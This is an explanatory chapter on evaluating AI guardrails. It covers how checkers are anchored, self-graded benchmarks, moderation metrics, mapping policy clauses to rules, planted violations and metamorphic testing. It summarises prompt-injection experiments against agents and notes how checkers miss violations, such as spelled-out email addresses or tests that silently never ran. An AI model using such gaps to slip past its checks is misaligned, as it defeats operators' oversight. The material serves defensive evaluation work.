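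### Classifying safeguards by the source of the verdict

Tracing also applies to the safeguard itself, apart from any score. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) classifies checking methods by their *anchor*, meaning what their verdicts rest on, and by what a pass guarantees. The examples in the last column apply the scheme to guardrails.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees | Example |
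|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own declaration | Nothing | A model that states its answer is safe |
| L1 | Fixed rules | That the text satisfies the rule | A pattern for email addresses |
| L2 | An objective fact or known correct label | That the items checked are correct | A platform's record that a customer approved a payment |
| L3 | A system that can decide one property in every case within its scope | That no case of that property slipped through | Software that tracks where confidential data can flow |
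| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, across the domain | A checker of formal mathematical proofs |
| L5 | Would cover any property at all | Impossible without restrictions | None |

The level depends on the anchor, not on how well the checker performs, so a rule that has never made a mistake is still at L1. Better tuning or more samples can improve a method within its level, but Yin holds that only a different anchor moves it up. L2 and L3 are the levels most often confused. An L2 method can confirm every item it is given without showing that it was given every relevant item.

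It is easy to place a method too high, as Yin's own corrections show. One fact-checking system came with a benchmark of human labels, and Yin first put it at L1 to L2. But the human labels supported only the benchmark, and a language model gave the verdicts in use, so Yin moved the system down to between L0 and L1. Another system checked claims against sources, which sounds objective, but a language model decided whether the source supported the claim, so Yin moved it from L2 to L0. An evaluator tracing a guardrail figure should check whether the monthly report relies on a model's opinion even though the test set has good labels.

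Yin also treats a second language model as no more independent than the first, arguing that the two share whatever mechanism generates their errors. This is a sensible default for an untested pair but too strong as a fixed rule, since the errors of two models with different developers and training data may overlap a lot or only a little.

### Two defences with the same zero

In a later paper, *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) applied the scheme to defences for AI agents and compared two pairs of them in an experiment. The agent could transfer money, send email, delete files and post comments. Yin wrote 50 scenarios, 30 with outside content designed to make the agent do something harmful and 20 with legitimate requests. Each harmful scenario came in 12 variants, giving 360 attempts per defence. An attempt counted as a success only if it changed something, such as an entry in a ledger.

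The first two defences worked outside the model. A confirmation gate blocked risky actions unless the platform had recorded the user's approval, and a second check limited actions to permitted recipients and values. The other two defences, a warning in the model's instructions and a keyword filter, were easy-to-add protections of the kind many developers try first.

| | Attempts that succeeded | Legitimate requests completed |
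|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Gate and limits on actions | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Warning and keyword filter | 0% | 0 of 20 |

The gate and the warning both score zero in the middle column, but for different reasons. With the gate in place, the model still proposed a harmful action in about half of the attempts, and the gate refused every one based on a record that the model could not alter. With the warning in place, the model proposed one in 23% of attempts but mostly left out the details needed to carry it out, so that zero depended on how this particular model reacted to a warning. The warning alone also stopped all 20 legitimate requests, whereas the keyword filter alone stopped none of them and let 20% of the harmful attempts succeed.

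The lesson about denominators is secure, because a rate computed only over attacks cannot show what happens to everyone else. The particular cost is less so. Yin also ran the defences on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark by other researchers, with 576 runs for each:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Useful work completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Gate | 0.5% | 79.7% |
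| Warning-based defence | 1.9% | 87.7% |

Here the gate reduced useful work more than the warning did. Three attacks succeeded with the gate and 11 with the warning, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance on a two-sided test (p = 0.056). On AgentDojo's three other sets of tasks, the gate's effect on attacks was indistinguishable from noise.

Yin attributes the gate's three failures to a type of action its rule did not cover, and says the guarantee holds within the gate's scope. This is reasonable if the operator wrote down the scope beforehand, but any defence has a perfect record if its failures can be excluded from the scope afterwards.

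The test is also small, and one person devised the classification, the scenarios and the defences. To classify defences, Yin used seven language-model raters, all from one model family, and no human raters. On a set of 22 agent defences, two of the raters agreed on 20. Yin accepts that such agreement shows others can reproduce the procedure, not that the categories are right. Judged by the table of sharing above, the raters' agreement is fairly weak evidence.

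Using an outside benchmark keeps a guardrail's developer from influencing the reference labels, but the labels can still be wrong. AgentDojo automatically decides whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the state of the simulated bank afterwards. An audit of the runs found that these official checks had missed 11 successful attacks out of 75, and an independent reviewer confirmed all 11.

### Developers who graded their own rules

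Some developers have recognised the problem and tried to limit it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks an agent's commands, file operations and web requests before they run, mostly with 170 written rules. The paper discusses "self-refereeing", the tendency of a benchmark to reflect a system's strengths when the same people develop both.

Yang used a first test set of 300 scenarios to develop the rules. Some of the scenarios use invented web addresses, and four rules existed only to recognise them. Yang moved those four into a separate file that the product does not load, and reported results with and without them. AgentTrust gives the expected verdict on 97.0% of scenarios with the extra rules and 95.0% without them, a difference of six scenarios. Yang uses the lower figure as the headline. Separating the rules was good practice, and it gives a rare direct measurement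 of how much a few test-specific rules can add to a score.

The labels are harder to separate from the guardrail's rules. Yang assigned them by a written procedure that asks whether the action is reversible, how far its effects reach and whether it involves credentials. The credentials question refers to a list of file types and names, several of which also appear in the rules. If a password sits in a file with an unlisted name, the labelling step and the rule may both miss it, and the score will count this as agreement. Yang recommends that outside annotators relabel a sample.

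The second set has 630 scenarios, which Yang wrote after freezing the rules, and covers tools and programming languages that the first set left out. Switching off the component that decodes disguised commands made no difference to the results on the first set, but on the second it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.4% to 15.7%. Neither set could measure another component, which looks for harmful sequences of individually harmless steps, because both test one action at a time.

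But when the second set exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. Yang discloses this and does not present the result as a test on unseen cases. The set was independent when Yang wrote it, but the published score measures the rules after Yang had used the set to correct them. The figure to ask for is the first-run score, before any patch.

Yang's paper gives two overall accuracy figures for this set, 96.7% and 95.4%. The breakdown printed with the 96.7% figure is more consistent with 95.4%. In it, the verdicts were correct for about 99% of the 188 safe actions, 96% of the 98 moderately risky ones and 93% of the 344 dangerous ones, which works out to roughly 95.3% overall.

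The mix of dangerous and safe actions also matters. More than half of the 630 scenarios are dangerous because Yang wanted to test blocking. On that mix, AgentTrust stops about 322 dangerous actions and flags about 4 safe ones. If the error rates stayed the same but only 2% of 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would stop about 187 dangerous actions and flag about 206 safe ones. An operator cannot apply the 95% to live use without knowing the mix there.

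*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a neighbouring field, offers a more complete case of single authorship. It presents a system that checks whether an organisation meets cybersecurity and privacy standards by comparing submitted evidence with written conditions, for example that at least 90% of accounts use a second login factor. On a simulated energy company, the system gave the expected answer in all 11 evaluations and found all three gaps the researchers had planted.

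The researchers acknowledge that one author wrote the rules, the evidence and the expected answers. They warn that criteria set by the designer risk "a benchmark that cannot fail", and they rightly read the perfect score as a sign that the system works as intended and is consistent with itself. If the author misunderstood a standard, the same error would appear in both the rule and the expected answer, so the test would not catch it.

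The researchers then compared the system's results with references they had not written. The US standards agency NIST publishes its own table of how requirements in different frameworks correspond, and 4 of the system's 7 correspondences matched it exactly. The researchers themselves judged the other three to be differences within the same family of controls, not errors. They also applied the system to public security data on Prometheus, an open-source project. It rated 8 of 10 controls as compliant and reported two gaps. Although the data came from outside, the system assessed it using the researchers' own rules, and no outside party supplied the correct answers. The exercise therefore shows that the system can process real data, but not how often its verdicts are right.

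The most informative check used deliberately awkward inputs. It showed that the system accepts evidence an organisation has declared but not substantiated, and that in numerical comparisons it cannot tell missing evidence from evidence that fails. The system's earlier score of eleven correct answers out of eleven had not revealed either fault.

### Published figures from platforms, vendors and laboratories

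The "proactive rate" that Meta reports for hate speech shows why the denominator matters. It is the share of the hate speech Meta acted on that its own systems found before a user reported it. In 2021 the rate on Facebook was about 97%, but internal documents disclosed that year estimated that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech on the platform.

Both numbers can be right. If users post 100,000 items of hate speech, the company acts on 4,000, and its systems found 3,880 of those before users reported them, the proactive rate is 97% and the company has acted on 4% of the hate speech. The proactive rate leaves out the other 96,000 items. Meta replied that removals were the wrong focus and pointed to prevalence, the share of content views that contain hate speech, which it put at about 0.05%. It also accepted that the proactive rate does not show what its systems miss.

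Prevalence is the better measure for this purpose because Meta estimates it by having people label a sample of what users saw. It resembles the remaining violation rate, weighted by views. It still depends on Meta's own definition of hate speech and its own reviewers, so in IEEE's terms it is an internal check. The proactive rate can show who finds the content that Meta removes, but not how much hate speech remains.

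The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. An evaluator should ask how the platform learned that a decision was wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts automatically, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 5,000. It could report an error rate of 0.5% of removals or 25% of appeals. Both figures omit wrongful removals that nobody appealed and posts that the system wrongly left up.

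Comparisons of guardrail products can use labels that don't come from the vendor. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guardrail models from several developers on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, whose creators supplied the labels. Its main figure is an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models are among those ranked, but says it did the analysis independently. It publishes its prompts and method, so others can repeat the work. An evaluator would still want to know who paid for the comparison and who chose the datasets.

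Tracing turns up three limits on what the ranking can support:

- The test covered users' prompts only. Artificial Analysis did not score any responses, so the ranking is no direct evidence about a model's performance as an output guardrail.
- The research institute AI2 created both WildGuard, one of the ranked models, and WildGuardTest, one of the three datasets. A third of WildGuard's headline score therefore comes from a test by its own developer.
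- Some models expect the operator to supply a policy, and Artificial Analysis wrote these. The one for Granite Guardian lists attempts to bypass a model's safeguards as something to block, and the one for gpt-oss-safeguard does not. The two models were working to different rules when the firm scored them against the same labels.

A test by a competitor needs the same scrutiny. Yang reports that NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails wrongly stopped 96.2% of safe actions in the first AgentTrust test set. Yang tested one component of the toolkit, using a custom prompt and the language model DeepSeek-V3 to give the verdicts. Yang attributes the result to NeMo's design for chatbots, not to tuning. But DeepSeek-V3 on its own, with a different short prompt, wrongly stopped only 7.5% of the same actions. Since the underlying model was the same, the prompt or the way Yang connected the parts must account for most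 of the difference. A buyer should therefore read the 96.2% as the error rate of Yang's set-up, not of NVIDIA's product.

AI laboratories also publish figures about their own safeguards. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks, described earlier, reflects only how often the classifier fired. It is good evidence that users will be interrupted less often, but the count would also fall if the classifier had begun to miss dangerous requests. Anthropic's assurance that the classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful content is not a recall figure. For that, an evaluator would need to know how many harmful requests were tested, how many the classifier caught, and who labelled them.

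## Checking the rules against the policy and planting known violations

In an earlier example, the checker missed 50 violations, including 40 that no rule covered. Applying the same rules again cannot reveal those 40, but an evaluator can find some of them by comparing the policy with the rules before testing anything.

### Mapping each clause to a rule

The evaluator splits the policy into clauses, each stating one thing the system must or must not do, and writes the rule that enforces each clause next to it. The table shows this for an invented company whose agent answers customers and buys supplies.

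| Policy clause | Rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never disclose a customer's email address | Mask text that matches the email pattern | Misses "mary at example dot com" |
| Get approval for purchases above EUR 5,000, except renewals of existing contracts | Hold every purchase above EUR 5,000 until a person approves it | The exception is gone, so renewals wait too |
| Do not buy from a supplier in which a member of staff has a financial interest | None | Every such purchase goes through |
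| None | Block any reply containing the word "lawsuit" | Nobody can say what the rule is for |

The mapping has to run in both directions because a clause without a rule leads to missed violations, and a rule without a clause usually leads to wrongful blocks. This check is necessary even when enforcement is reliable. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes a system that can translate a policy from English into formal rules and that blocks any agent action that breaks them. Its guarantees hold only if the rules faithfully represent what the user intended, so they do not cover an unsafe action that the rules permit.

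Some commercial products help customers compare rules with the policy they came from. AWS sells a service that turns a document such as an HR handbook into logical rules and tests a model's answers against them. Customers can review those rules against the original wording, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). The "fidelity report" described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* splits the document into numbered statements and shows which rules each one supports. It also scores coverage, or how much of the document the rules represent, and accuracy, or how faithfully they represent it. These scores can differ widely because a single perfect rule from a long handbook would be accurate but cover almost nothing. The service produces the report automatically, so the scores can guide where to look first, but someone who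 knows the policy still has to read the statements that have no rule.

Splitting a policy into clauses is hard because obligations do not always contain the word "must". Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, present a method for measuring whether a language model complies with any rulebook a user supplies. They extracted 1,003 candidate obligations from eleven documents, including financial regulations and the specifications that AI developers publish for their own models. A panel of three language models then discarded obligations that an AI system could not itself keep or break in a single response or tool call. A human expert, who did not know the panel's decisions, reviewed 18 of the discarded items from developers' specifications and would have kept 10. Rhodes and Singer attribute this to the way these specifications often describe the assistant's behavior without phrasing it as a rule.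 An evaluator who searches a policy for "must" and "shall" will probably miss such clauses too.

Another technique, back-translation, tests the rules that do exist. A language model writes each rule back as an English sentence, and a separate check compares that sentence with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) applied this to rules about who may access what. The check sent only 10.5% of the policy's sentences to a person for review and found 26 of 31 errors, while wrongly flagging about one correct rule in 40. But back-translation starts from a rule, so it can't detect a clause that was never turned into one.

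The policy's owner needs to decide what a vague clause means before anyone can map it to a rule. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a way to convert policy documents into machine-readable rules, and warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording may make those rules incomplete or incorrect.

### Qualifiers lost in translation

A mapping can look complete even when a rule omits part of its clause. The expert in Rhodes and Singer's study also compared 56 extracted rules with their source passages and judged 53 of them, or 94.6%, to be faithful. Yet the expert's notes show that several "faithful" rules had lost a qualifier. One prohibition omitted its exemption for cases where complying would enable a more severe harm. A directive about instructions from other AI agents omitted that the assistant need not follow them and should use context to decide. The 94.6% figure is therefore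 too high for an evaluator who cares about exceptions, and it rests on one person's judgement.

Rhodes and Singer test models against the extracted rules. If those rules omit an exemption, a model that correctly relies on it is counted as violating the rule, so they conclude that lost qualifiers inflate measured violations and never suppress them. In a guardrail, the same loss causes wrongful blocks, such as the blocked contract renewals in the table.

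I think their conclusion holds for exemptions from a prohibition but not for all qualifiers. If a policy lets an agent share an order history "with the account holder" and the rule omits that phrase, the checker will miss violations. An evaluator can search the policy for words such as "unless", "except", "only" and "with", and confirm that each has a counterpart in the rule.

### Facts the checker never receives

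Even a perfectly worded rule fails if the checker lacks the facts the rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet is a headcount-planning document that HR has left there temporarily, and only HR and management may see it. The request is legitimate and the file's title doesn't show that access is restricted, but sharing the file breaks the policy.

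Wu and Gong of Atlassian call this a *policy-invisible violation*. The user has asked for the action and it looks appropriate, but it breaks a rule that depends on information the model can't see. They list eight categories. In one, the recipient has left the company or finished a contract. In another, the assistant reads a confidential report early in a session and later includes it in a summary for an outside partner.

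Wu and Gong ran five models on 60 risky and 60 safe cases. People reviewed all 600 runs and found 304 violations. A simple checker that looked for signs such as sums of money or the word "salary" caught 122 of them (40%), with five false alarms. Wu and Gong kept this checker basic on purpose and do not present it as a match for commercial products. Better patterns would presumably catch more violations, but matching patterns in an email cannot reveal that its recipient's contract has expired.

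Wu and Gong also built a checker with access to company records, such as each document's permitted audience and each contact's status. It caught 267 of the 304 violations, or 88%, again with five false alarms. They attribute 24 of the 37 misses to edge cases that the rules did not cover. Wu and Gong wrote both the rules and the records, and the records were complete, so a real company should expect a lower catch rate.

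The clause-to-rule table therefore needs another column, listing the facts needed to decide each clause and whether the checker receives them. For example, a rule for the clause about staff members' financial interests would achieve nothing without a register of those interests. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), most of the requirements generated for an airline's customer-service agent were about procedure, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change after seeing a full summary. A checker that reads only the arguments of a tool call cannot verify that confirmation.

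A checker can also approve a wrong answer because the policy leaves out a relevant fact. AWS warns that a "VALID" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The checker may find this valid if no variable records whether a note is fake.

### A list that found nothing

The compliance company Vanta encountered the limits of a rule list in *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026). The study asked language models to write programs and checked the results against SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect data. Before seeing any code, the researchers listed four forbidden acts: making stored files public, storing passwords unsafely, writing credentials into the code and logging personal data. A scorer that matched text patterns then raised ten flags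 across 16 programs. All ten were false alarms, so by this list the programs contained no forbidden acts.

The researchers suspected the list was incomplete and added five more kinds of act. They then found three serious defects in the same, unchanged files. One program exposed a debugging console that let outsiders run code on the server, and it let anyone download uploaded documents without logging in. Another program also allowed downloads without a login, and had a page that returned every stored name and email address. The earlier count of zero therefore meant only that they had found none of the four kinds of act originally on the list. The researchers disclose that they had read the code before extending the list, so these findings do not show how common such defects are.

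SOC 2 requires companies to authorise access by role, but it does not state that a download page without a login breaks this requirement, so somebody has to work out which acts would break each clause. Having one rule for every clause can still leave most of those acts uncovered, so it helps to ask people who have not seen the rules how they would break each clause.

The Vanta study also shows why someone has to check a scorer's passes. The pattern scorer made 216 judgements on the original checklists. A language model that assessed the meaning of the code, without seeing those judgements, disagreed with 27 of them. The pattern scorer was harsher in 21 of those cases. In one program, a safeguard rejected network access from any address, and the scorer flagged the safeguard as allowing that access.

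People then reviewed every item the scorer had failed, but they reviewed passes only where the language model disagreed. The paper reports that the scorer never gave a program a higher total than the human reviewers did. This is weak evidence that the scorer errs on the strict side, because a review that concentrates on failures will mostly raise scores. When the researchers tested a newer model, they also checked the passes and found a database that, outside production, was set to discard its data when deleted. The scorer had missed this because the program computed the setting instead of writing it out.

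Operators who review only blocked drafts have the same blind spot, since they never see a missed violation.

### Planting violations

A planted violation is a test output that the evaluator already knows breaks the policy. The idea comes from mutation testing, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s to test a program's tests. The tester introduces a small fault, for example by changing a limit from 5,000 to 50,000, and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they would also miss that fault if a programmer introduced it by accident. To test a guardrail's checker in the same way, the evaluator edits a compliant draft so that it breaks one clause of the policy, then sees whether the checker flags it.

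Mutating the rules is also useful because it tests the planted cases. If an evaluator raises the spending limit in the rule to EUR 50,000 and every planted case still gets the same verdict, the set contains no unapproved purchase between the old and new limits. A good score on that set therefore can't show whether the limit is right.

Test cases should come from every clause of the policy, including clauses that have no rule. The checker will fail the cases from clauses without a rule, and the score should reflect that. Each clause needs several kinds of violation, such as a customer's email address written in the usual form, spelled out in words, and included in a file that a tool writes.

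Someone who didn't write the rules should write the planted cases, working only from the policy. *Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) shows both the value of planted cases and the trouble with writing them yourself. Dhuri built nine checkers for faults in generated code, such as rounding errors in money calculations. Each checker had to flag 11 known-bad samples and pass 11 known-good ones. Dhuri also wrote a weak and a strong solution to each of 50 tasks, and the checkers got all 50 pairs right.

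The checkers had to pass these tests before the study began, so their perfect score does not estimate recall. Dhuri states that the checkers accept lower recall to avoid false alarms. They could pass every planted sample and still miss many real faults, especially because one person wrote the rules, the checkers and the samples. The samples are still useful for catching regressions, and Dhuri turned two faults found in the checkers during development into permanent tests.

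Each planted violation also needs a compliant near-twin that differs only in the fact that determines whether the clause is violated. An unapproved purchase of EUR 5,001 goes with one of EUR 5,000, and "mary at example dot com" goes with "support at example dot com", the company's public help address. Without the twins, a checker that blocks everything gets a perfect score. Wu and Gong made their safe cases this way, by keeping the same action and changing the recipient or document to a permitted one. The strictest scoring method counts a pair as correct only if the checker blocks the violation and passes the twin.

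To test the checker, it is also better to plant finished outputs than prompts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends suites of prompts that probe what a system must not do, for testing both individual filters and the whole system. Prompts are the right choice for the whole system, but a model may refuse a prompt written to provoke a violation, and then the checker has nothing to catch. A model may also break the policy in a case designed to be safe. Wu and Gong's reviewers changed 32 of the 600 labels that came with the cases after reading what the models had done. An evaluator who plants prompts also has to read the outputs before calculating a score.

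### What 57 out of 60 means

Suppose that an evaluator plants five violations for each of 12 clauses and the checker catches 57 of the 60. Its recall on the planted cases is 95%. With so few cases, the evaluator should also report an interval. The Wilson method, which Rhodes and Singer use for their own small samples, gives a 95% interval of

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where r is the share caught, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For 57 out of 60 this comes to about 86% to 98%. The simpler textbook formula, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), would give an upper limit above 100%.

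The interval is calculated as if the 60 cases were independent draws from a larger pool of similar cases. If the author wrote five light rewordings of one idea for each clause, the cases provide closer to 12 independent tests than 60, and the interval should be wider. Results for single clauses are much less certain. Even if the checker catches all five violations of a clause, the interval for that clause runs from about 57% to 100%.

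However narrow its interval, this figure doesn't measure recall on real traffic, because the evaluator chose the mix of cases. Suppose all three misses were email addresses spelled out in words, so the checker caught two of the five cases for that clause and every case for the other clauses. In the running example, 200 of 10,000 real drafts break the policy. If 83 of those 200 are spelled-out addresses and the checker again catches two in five, it catches 33 of them and all 117 others, or 150 of 200. The same checker then has a recall of 95% on planted cases and 75% on real drafts. If spelled-out addresses were only 1% of real violations, its recall on real drafts would be above 99%.

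It would help to reweight the clauses by how often users' requests lead to each kind of violation, but the operator rarely knows those frequencies. Real violations may also be harder to recognise than planted ones of the same kind, and some will be of a kind nobody thought to plant. To find out, the operator needs people to label a sample of real outputs.

The twins have a similar limitation. If the checker blocks six of the 60 twins, it blocks 10% of them, while in the running example it wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary compliant drafts. These figures can both be correct because the twins are right beside the boundary.

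The planted score does support claims about particular weaknesses. Three missed addresses prove that the checker has a gap, whatever the overall percentage, and the operator can fix it. The score also allows a fair comparison between two checkers on the same cases, provided neither developer has used those cases for tuning or training. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* notes that fixed sets tend to become stale as models and their uses change, so the set needs new cases from time to time.

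### Making sure the test ran

A guardrail can get a perfect score on planted tests because the tests did not run. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, an automatic check that decides whether a new version of software can be released, for software that looked for specified conditions in stored sensor data. In one recorded run, the gate passed in 48 seconds. One part had run neither of its two checks, which were meant to confirm that the software stays silent when it should, and another part had run only six of its eight. The gate kept passing in this state for about two weeks.

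The cause was a database that nobody had set up in the test environment. Every check that needed it failed with an error, and the gate recorded those checks as unavailable. The gate then counted violations only among checks that had produced a result. No check had produced one, so the count was zero and the gate passed.

Jeon's repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which counts as a failure. The gate now calculates the expected number of checks from the case definitions, compares it with the number that ran, and prints both. A hard-coded number would go out of date as soon as somebody added a case. The next run failed because only six of the eight checks had run, a result that had been passing for two weeks. The gate passed again only after the missing checks were working.

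Jeon also recommends testing any such gate with an input for which nothing runs. Of the 11 tests written for the repaired gate, six failed on the old version. Outsiders cannot inspect the system because it is private and Jeon has removed its identifying details, but the fault is easy to reproduce. If a checker catches 20 of 60 planted violations and times out on the other 40, a test script that drops the errors will report 100% recall. Under Jeon's rule, the script would report that 20 of 60 cases ran, and the test would fail.

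The repair did not improve the checks. Separate work, not the gate, revealed that one of the detectors behind the gate was triggering by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. A count of completed checks shows that the test ran, but planted cases are still needed to show whether the checker can tell a violation from its twin.

An average can also hide missing items. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (Kong and Cao, 2026) describes a gate for an AI model that audits websites for repetition. The gate withholds the model's scores unless a whole panel of outputs passes several tests, including one on the evidence the model cites from each page. Kong and Cao planted 16 invalid panels with faults such as reversed rankings and false citations, and the gate withheld the scores for all 16.

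But the gate judged evidence by pooling all the citations and calculating the share that were correct, so an output that cited nothing did not lower the share. Kong and Cao then planted eight more invalid panels in which at least one output had missing, too little or too much evidence, and the gate released all eight. After they required every output to cite between two and four pieces of evidence, the gate released none of the eight and still released eight valid panels. Kong and Cao wrote this second set for a gap they already knew about, so it confirms the repair but cannot rule out other gaps, just as the original score of 16 out of 16 did not rule out this one.

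## Testing consistency under controlled changes

Planted violations work as tests because the evaluator knows the right verdict in advance. An operator also has thousands of real drafts without reference labels, and can use them to test the checker through *metamorphic testing*. The evaluator changes a draft in a known way, runs the checker on both versions, and sees whether the two verdicts are consistent given that change. This can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows which verdict is right.

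### A relation between two answers

The method began as an answer to the oracle problem in ordinary software. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, observed that testers usually learned nothing more from a test once the program had passed it. They proposed assuming that the program still had a fault and building new tests from the old one. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so a program that returns 34 for one and 31 for the other has made at least one mistake.

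*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses the standard textbook example, the sine function. For every angle, sin(x) = sin(180° − x), so the sines of 130° and 50° must be equal. If a program returns 0.643 for 130° and 0.766 for 50°, the tester can tell it has a fault without looking up either sine.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as an implication:

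Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here f is the program. With two inputs, the tester starts with x₁, the *source input*, and makes x₂, the *follow-up input*, from it. Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, such as x₂ = 180° − x₁, and Rₒ is the relation the outputs should then have, such as f(x₁) = f(x₂). The rule that Rₒ must hold whenever Rᵢ does is a *metamorphic relation*. A program violates it when Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not.

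*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness, so a program that violates one must have a fault. Satisfying the relation is not sufficient, however, because a program that returned 0 for every angle would also pass the sine test.

### Relations for a guardrail

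For a guardrail, f is the checker. In the earlier notation, F(u, w) is 1 if the checker blocks draft w, written in response to prompt u, and 0 if it lets the draft through. The evaluator keeps the prompt u fixed and changes w to w′.

| Relation | Change to the draft | Expected verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | The wording changes and the meaning does not | F(u, w′) = F(u, w) |
| Flip | The one offending element goes | F(u, w) = 1 and F(u, w′) = 0 |
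| Never more lenient | More harmful content is added | F(u, w′) ≥ F(u, w) |

If a draft discloses a customer's email address, rewriting the sentences around the address should not change the guardrail's verdict. Replacing the address with the company's public help address should change the verdict from block to pass. Adding a second customer's address should never turn a block into a pass.

An evaluator can test the same-verdict relation on any draft, labelled or not. Testing the flip relation requires knowing that the draft breaks the policy and which element is responsible. The near-twins in the previous section are flip pairs. An evaluator can also make flip pairs in the other direction, by adding one offending element to a compliant draft. The test should require the checker to block the violation and pass its harmless twin. If it only required the two verdicts to differ, a checker that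 did the reverse would satisfy it.

The never-more-lenient relation resembles an example from Segura and colleagues, in which adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results. If the checker gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the evaluator can detect a breach only with drafts that the checker originally blocked. If it also returns a risk score, the evaluator can test every draft, since the score should not fall when the content gets worse.

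An evaluation needs some flip pairs, which are pairs of inputs that should get opposite verdicts. The other two relations require only that the verdict stay the same or not become more lenient, so a useless checker that blocks everything or blocks nothing satisfies both. Either checker fails every flip pair because its verdict never changes.

Whether a relation holds depends on the policy. In an example from Cho and colleagues, replacing "tallest" with the synonym "highest" in a question about buildings should not change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may reasonably raise its score for positivity. Similarly, rewording a message politely does not undo the disclosure of an address, but it may remove the violation if the clause forbids rudeness.

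### Running the test

1. Pick the relations from the policy. For each clause, write down which changes cannot matter to it, and which single change would create or remove a violation.
2. Generate the pairs, starting from drafts that the checker passed as well as drafts that it blocked. Read a sample of the pairs before using them.
3. Run the checker on both members of every pair, and more than once if its verdicts vary.
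4. Give the breaches to people who judge each member against the policy without seeing the checker's verdicts.
5. Report the number of pairs, breaches and confirmed breaches separately for each relation.

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea behind the first step to whole models, deriving tests from the safety claims in a model's own documentation rather than from a ready-made list of relations. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, suggests that a team start with five to ten relations specific to its system. It also helps to vary the relations. Segura and colleagues report that relations differ in the faults they can detect, and that the better ones make the program's second run as different as possible from its first. For a checker, this suggests including thorough rewrites as well as small edits.

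A language model asked to write a harmless near-copy of a harmful message may produce one that is still harmful. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms, using many test messages written by language models, including such near-copies. A separate model judged 38 of the 71 near-copies from one generator to be still harmful, compared with 4 of 90 from another. Tuzhykov clarified the instructions and regenerated the faulty group. Without that check, the service's correct flags on those messages would have been counted as errors.

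The third step requires repeated runs because a checker may give the same message different decisions. Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 messages to the service three times, and 74 of them (3.2%) received a different decision in at least one run. Any two runs differed on about 2% of the messages. An evaluator who changed nothing would therefore have found "breaches" in about 2% of pairs, so a breach rate of 3% under some relation would be weak evidence that the change made a difference.

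### Four hundred flagged outputs

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator takes 400 outputs that the checker flagged, rewords each one while trying to keep its content the same, and runs the checker again. The checker still flags 340 but passes 60, so the raw breach rate for this relation is 60 / 400 = 15%.

People then read the 60 pairs. In 48, the reworded output still broke the policy, so the checker missed a violation that it had caught in the original wording. In the other 12, the rewording accidentally removed the violation, perhaps by dropping the customer's name, so the checker was right to pass the new version. The confirmed inconsistency rate is 48 / 400 = 12%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 16%.

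The reviewers should also read the original outputs, because a flagged output is not necessarily a violation. In the earlier example, about 40% of blocked drafts were compliant. If the original and its rewording both comply with the policy, the guardrail was still inconsistent, but its mistake was blocking the original. The reviewers should count these cases separately.

The 340 pairs without a breach can also contain faulty rewordings. Suppose people read a random 68 of them and find four in which the rewording removed the violation. That suggests about 20 in all 340. Excluding those and the 12 leaves 368 valid pairs, which raises the confirmed inconsistency to 48 / 368, or 13%. In those 20 or so pairs, the checker also wrongly blocked the reworded output, even though the pairs counted as successes under the same-verdict relation.

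The 12% measures how fragile the checker's catches are to rewording. Reporting it as the checker's miss rate would be a mistake, because all 400 outputs were ones the checker had blocked, so the test left out any violation it had missed in the original wording.

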